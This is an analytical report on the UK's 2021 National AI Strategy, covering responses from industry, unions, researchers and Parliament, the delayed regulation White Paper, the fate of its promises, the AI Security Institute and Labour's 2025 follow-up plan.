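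They also wrote that the government "must now back up these commitments with required funding in the upcoming Spending Review", naming horizon scanning, progress monitoring, safety research and more computing capacity for academics. On computing, ministers had promised only a review of the country's needs. Both men worked in the field that would benefit, and praise was a sensible way to encourage the government to follow through. Their statement is therefore better evidence that they welcomed the strategy's direction than that they thought the commitments were enough.

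Others who followed the subject were also pleased, and said so online. One was impressed by the quality of the advice the government had evidently received. Much of the discussion was about the layout of the PDF. The campaign continued into 2022, when Ord, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Angus Mercer wrote another paper on AI risk and biosecurity, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's *Extreme Risks and The UK National Resilience Strategy*.

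### UK policy on the risk in late 2026

Britain now has a well-funded public body that studies dangerous AI. Ritchie and colleagues trace it to 2023, after ChatGPT had drawn much more attention to the subject. Rishi Sunak's government set up a £100 million taskforce, at first largely to give Britain its own AI capabilities, then turned it towards safety and made it the AI Safety Institute in November that year. Its purpose was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from unexpected advances. This seems very similar to the monitoring promised in 2021, but Ritchie and colleagues mention the strategy separately and don't describe it as the institute's origin.

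However, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Jade Leung co-wrote *Future Proof*. She is now chief technology officer of the institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, and the prime minister's adviser on AI. Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote the 2025 history, also worked on *Future Proof*.

The institute, known as AISI, says it has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Its budget is over a hundred times what Ord and colleagues had wanted for foresight and progress tracking, though AISI does far more than that, including testing new models. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that AISI was the only body outside the USA to get early access to the Mythos models made by Anthropic, an American AI company.

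Legislation has been slower. Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce "binding regulation" for the few companies building the most powerful models, but a year after winning the election it had not done so. The government was still discussing the risk in November 2026, when the institute sent a letter about it on the 29th and Andy Burnham, the prime minister, gave a warning the next day.

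## How was the strategy received, and what became of its promises?

Outside the small group concerned with AGI, people who responded to the strategy in autumn 2021 mostly wrote about money, jobs and regulation. Nearly all of them welcomed it, but they disagreed about whether the government would carry it out and whether it had left out anything important. Later events have settled some of those arguments.

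### Praise in the press release

The UK government's launch press release included 14 endorsements besides Philp's own quotation. Three came from inside the state: the government's chief scientific adviser, the interim chair of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, and the head of AI at NHSX, the health service's technology unit. Sir Adrian Smith, who ran The Alan Turing Institute, called the strategy "a major moment", but ministers had given his institute several tasks under it. Some executives used their endorsements partly to advertise. BT's mentioned more than a hundred new data jobs, and Nvidia's mentioned its Cambridge-1 supercomputer.

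Press officers choose whom to quote and are unlikely to include an attack, so the praise is weak evidence of what the industry thought. The hints of impatience are more informative. Hassabis said he was "excited to see how it translates into action". Jacqueline de Rojas, the president of techUK, said more bluntly that the government "must now focus on operationalising the strategy".

### Would there be any money?

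The CBI (2021), the main employers' lobby, called the strategy "a crucial step" but described the coming spending review as "a perfect chance to match rhetoric with action". The University of Birmingham's commentary, which had noted the lack of new investment, was otherwise among the warmest independent responses. The university was pleased that most recommendations from earlier expert reports had survived, and said the strategy felt "community-driven" rather than political. It also warned that Britain could lose its place among the leading countries if funding was long delayed. Universities had a reason to press this point, since they would receive much of any new money.

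The journalist Chris Middleton's article *National AI Strategy - can the UK be the superpower it imagines itself to be?* (2021) was harsher. He argued that the £2.3 billion of past spending was so large only because ministers had counted related technologies, such as self-driving vehicles. The total was broad, as he said, but excluding those vehicles would still leave about £2 billion. He also noted that most of the strategy's detail covered only the next 12 months, and saw this as a sign of "real tactical urgency".

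Middleton's more serious complaint was about the lack of continuity. Ministers had scrapped the Industrial Strategy that spring, which he thought had worked well for AI, and had given the new plan to people who were days into their jobs. Labour's shadow science minister, Chi Onwurah, made a similar complaint about science policy in 2022. She counted five changes of science minister in less than three years and listed about a dozen strategies, roadmaps and reorganisations. She had a political interest in criticising the government, but science ministers did change often.

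The critics were right about the document, but ministers fairly quickly found some money for the strategy, mostly for training and research. The government announced the extra scholarships and research awards within weeks, added 1,000 PhD places in spring 2022, and widened tax relief on research to cover data and cloud computing. By July 2022 it was also offering businesses £35 million for AI projects.

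### Jobs and rights at work

The least enthusiastic response on launch day came from Prospect, a union with more than 150,000 members, including scientists and technology specialists. In *Disappointing that AI strategy has virtually nothing on privacy, employment rights* (2021), the union's research director, Andrew Pakes, objected to employers using AI to monitor and "micro-manage" staff, and wanted workers to help design the rules. He also said there was "a lot to recommend" in the strategy, but Computer Weekly's *UK government launches first national artificial intelligence strategy* omitted that phrase when quoting him, which made him sound more hostile than he was.

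In *IFOW responds to UK Government AI Strategy*, Anna Thomas (2021) shared the concern but was friendlier to the strategy. She ran the Institute for the Future of Work, a research body that had recommended developing AI outside London and the South East, and she welcomed the government's plan to do so. She also wanted new digital rights for workers and an "Accountability for Algorithms Act" to deal with the harm automated systems could do at work.

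Nick Fletcher, the Conservative MP for Don Valley in South Yorkshire, made the most alarming version of the argument in a short debate on 20 October. He listed occupations such as driving, call-centre work and warehousing that employed nearly four million people. He said that most of those jobs would become redundant "in the coming years" and that the strategy did little to acknowledge it. He gave no evidence for "most", and the number of people in an occupation is a poor guide to how many of them AI will replace.

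George Freeman, the science minister, who shared responsibility for the Office for AI with Philp, replied that computing had caused similar fears and then created hundreds of thousands of jobs. He said the government's aim was "redeployment rather than unemployment". Like Philp in his written answers, he pointed to the master's conversion courses. These were a poor answer to Fletcher, because master's students normally need a degree already and 2,500 places are very few compared with four million jobs. Freeman also remarked that no opposition members were present.

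Prospect's criticism has held up well. When ministers reported on the strategy's progress in July 2022, they listed nothing on employment rights. In a UK Parliament debate in July 2026, a speaker was still calling for employers to be required to disclose their use of AI and for staff to have a right to negotiate over it.

### The argument over regulation

The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, published the most detailed criticism of the strategy, *Regulate to innovate* (2021), two months after the launch. It called regulation "the missing link" in Britain's plans for AI. The institute welcomed the detail on investment and adoption but noted that ministers had surveyed several ways to regulate AI without saying which they preferred. Ministers had also promised to protect "fundamental values", "our ethical values" and "UK values", among others, but had defined none of them.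 A regulator would need those definitions before it could enforce the values.

The institute made nine recommendations for the White Paper. The most important was to create a central body to oversee new legal rules on AI that would apply in every sector. Each regulator would then write a code of practice for its own field, and regulators would get more money and possibly more powers. The institute also wanted better protection for journalists, academics and whistleblowers who expose harmful systems, since officials would not find every problem.

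The institute argued partly on economic grounds that companies can experiment more freely when they know what the law requires, that people are more willing to use technology they trust, and that exporters have to meet foreign rules anyway. This is a good argument against treating all regulation as a cost, but it depends on clear rules, and the institute accepted that AI would be hard to define and regulate.

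Middleton had made the point about foreign rules more narrowly. British firms relied on an EU decision that Britain protected personal data adequately, and he thought loosening data protection to help AI could put that decision at risk.

Parliament's cross-party group on AI had held three meetings to collect ideas for the strategy. The last was on 20 September (Lord Holmes, 2021), two days before publication and too late to make much difference. In March 2022 the group met again to discuss what was missing. According to APPG AI's *Artificial Intelligence, Policy & Regulation* (2022), 53% of survey respondents thought governance was the pillar to prioritise, against 11% for the AI ecosystem and 4% for spreading the benefits. The group did not give the number of respondents, and people who join a policy group on AI probably care about governance more than most.

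All five experts at the meeting welcomed the strategy. Two of them, from the AI Council and Innovate UK, belonged to bodies that were helping to shape or deliver it. They had different ideas about what to add:

- Michael Wooldridge, an Oxford computer scientist, was worried about who could enter the field. Top universities favour applicants with further maths, which he said many state schools do not offer. In 2016 only 37 black students had got the highest grade in it.
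- Scott Steedman of the British Standards Institution wanted as little regulation as would prevent harm, with technical standards doing much of the work.
- Caroline Gorski of Rolls-Royce wanted clearer direction from government, because companies had gone from almost no ethics frameworks for AI in 2019 to hundreds. She also thought that the Treasury and the departments for education, defence and transport should help to deliver the strategy.

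The government came closest to replying on regulation on 23 November, six days before the Ada Lovelace Institute published its report, when Philp spoke to a Lords committee. He said he did not want to stifle technology companies with "excessive regulation", but he expected regulation based on broad principles to spread because Parliament could not anticipate every case. The committee had earlier asked for a statutory body to coordinate the regulators. Philp defended the voluntary forum that four regulators had already set up, saying it had been much quicker to create, but added that "nothing is set in stone". He was closer to the critics on principles and coordination than on new legal powers.

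### The White Paper, a year late

Both sides had to wait for the White Paper, which ministers had promised for early 2022. Tabitha Goldstaub, who chaired the AI Council, had said in ITPro's *Building an AI superpower* that it could put Britain on the path to being an AI superpower, although "further actions will also be required".

The White Paper had not appeared by 25 May, when peers debated AI in the UK Parliament (2022). Lord Clement-Jones, who had chaired the Lords committee on AI, called the strategy's objectives "absolutely spot on" but complained that "we still await" the proposals on governance. He thought the government was still arguing internally over whether to set common rules or let each sector have its own. For Labour, Baroness Merron said that above all the strategy had to "deliver on what it promises", and asked how effective it had been so far. Lord Parkinson, replying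 for DCMS, said that the White Paper would come "later this year", and repeated this in the UK Parliament on 5 July.

Philp resigned two days later. On 18 July the government published a shorter policy paper. In *AI*, Dorries (2022) told MPs that the paper set out the government's "emerging pro-innovation approach". Ministers now expected the White Paper "towards the end of the year". They published it on 29 March 2023, about a year late and 18 months after the strategy.

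Political upheaval explains some of the delay. Between July 2022 and the following March, Britain had two new prime ministers, and the technology brief moved from DCMS to a new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. But ministers had already missed the first deadline while Johnson and Philp were still in office. Clement-Jones's explanation, that ministers had not yet agreed on a policy, fits that earlier period better.

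The White Paper set out five principles for regulators to apply in their own sectors. Paul Scully, then the technology minister, listed them as safety, security and robustness; appropriate transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress (being able to challenge a decision and have it put right). This approach was a mild version of the third option in the strategy.

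The critics got part of what they had wanted. Thomas had asked for an "overarching, principles-led regime" and an Act, but the White Paper offered only the principles. The Ada Lovelace Institute had wanted rules with legal force, and its *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023) made 18 recommendations for strengthening the new proposals. Labour told MPs in June 2023 that the government had "failed even to cover the basics" and was putting off decisions with consultations that could take two years.

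According to APPG AI's *Feedback on the Government Response to the White Paper Consultation* (2024), ministers responded to the consultation on 6 February 2024. The White Paper itself had been due about two years earlier. Labour has not moved quickly on legislation either. When questioned in the Lords in November 2025, a minister would not confirm the timing of any AI bill, according to the UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025).

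The delay may have had one advantage, since a White Paper written before ChatGPT came out in November 2022 would probably have needed revising within a year. But that was luck, and in the meantime businesses went without the certainty Philp had promised them.

### How the other promises fared

The White Paper was one of the later promises, but others slipped too:

| Promise | Due | What happened |
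|---|---|---|
| Detailed plan for the first stage | Later in 2021 | Published July 2022 as the AI Action Plan |
| Indicators of success | No date | Still in development in July 2022 |
| Defence AI Strategy | Within 3 months | Published by July 2022, at least five months late |
| AI Standards Hub pilot | Within 6 months | Announced January 2022 |
| Analysis of algorithmic transparency | Within 6 months | Standard published and first pilots complete by July 2022 |
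| Compute review | Within 6 months | Under way in July 2022; final report March 2023 |
| White Paper on regulation | Early 2022 | Published March 2023 |

The AI Standards Hub was the most successful of the strategy's commitments. The Turing Institute led the pilot with the British Standards Institution and the National Physical Laboratory, and Philp was answering MPs' questions about it by March 2022. The government also exceeded its commitment on transparency, producing a standard when it had promised only an analysis with a view to one. Clement-Jones pointed out that nothing made public bodies comply with it, and said the Home Office still seemed to be "a law unto itself".

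The delivery plan was more disappointing. At the launch, DCMS had promised an "execution and monitoring plan to track the success of the strategy". The plan the government published ten months later was mostly a list of things that departments had done or announced. Some were substantial, such as an £8.5 million research programme on AI ethics and regulation, run with the Ada Lovelace Institute. Others had little to do with a national strategy, such as an update to a map of crops in England. Merron had asked in May for an assessment of how well the strategy was working, but the plan did not contain one.

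In their progress report, ministers did not mention the National AI Research and Innovation Programme by name, although it was the first action under Pillar 1. They also reported nothing on the four promises about long-term risk, including the horizon scanning due within six months. Officials may have been working on these without saying so, but one would expect a progress report to mention them.

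The most serious gap was probably in the indicators. Ministers said they were collecting baseline figures on the size of the AI sector and would revisit them in yearly updates of the plan. Any measurement of the strategy's effect would therefore start at least ten months after its launch.

### A second ten-year plan

Labour won the general election in July 2024 and published its own plan, the UK Government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), the following January, a little over three years into a strategy meant to last ten. The UK Government's *Prime Minister sets out blueprint to turbocharge AI* (2025) promised "a decade of national renewal" and described the plan as a "marked move" from the previous government's approach. But the ambition was much the same. Future Timeline (2025), a website about future technology, quoted the government's description of the plan as "a plan to make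 our country an AI superpower", the phrase Conservative ministers had used in 2021.

The biggest change was on compute. In 2021 ministers had promised only a review, with no long-term goal that had a number and a date. techUK's *The UK's AI moment* reported that Labour promised 20 times as much public computing capacity by 2030, with funding committed for ten years. Ministers followed this with a roadmap for compute and announced that Britain's most powerful supercomputer was coming online, according to the UK Government's *Engines of AI primed to accelerate new breakthroughs*.

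Labour's plan drew similar reactions. techUK again wanted swift action and looked to the next spending review for funding. The Conservative politician Alan Mak, in *Labour is squandering Britain's lead on the AI revolution*, complained that the plan had no "concrete actions, funding and metrics for success". The plan did include metrics for compute, and his complaint applied more to his own party's strategy. The academics Nathan Critch and Luke, in *What do we Know About Labour's AI Policy, and will it Work?*, were more worried about practical obstacles, chiefly Britain's lack of the hardware and energy infrastructure needed for large-scale AI.

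In January 2026 the UK Government (2026) published a progress update on the plan's first year. Keir Starmer's government, which had launched the plan, ended later that year. His ministers had reported in *Investment in British AI companies hits record levels* that British AI companies raised £2.9 billion in a single year, compared with £1.78 billion in 2020. The two figures may not cover the same companies, and without indicators from the start it is very hard to say whether the 2021 strategy contributed to the increase.

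Middleton's complaint about constant change now looks like the most perceptive of the early criticisms. The Academy of Social Sciences' *Britain's Lost Advantage* makes the same complaint about successive governments, which have "relaunched, renamed and repealed" industrial strategy and left "a patchwork of pilots". Some of the strategy's work, including the five principles, survived the changes of minister, but the government stopped treating the document as its plan for the decade.

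The debate has also moved on to how far Britain should depend on American technology, a question that received little attention in 2021. The Ada Lovelace Institute had raised part of it in a footnote, warning that wider use of AI might mostly benefit a few large American companies that buy up smaller ones. *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026), from the foreign-policy institute Chatham House, argues that a strategy based on closeness to the USA alone "looks less sensible with every passing day". It reports growing public support for limits on foreign ownership of infrastructure, and similar worries in Paris and Berlin.
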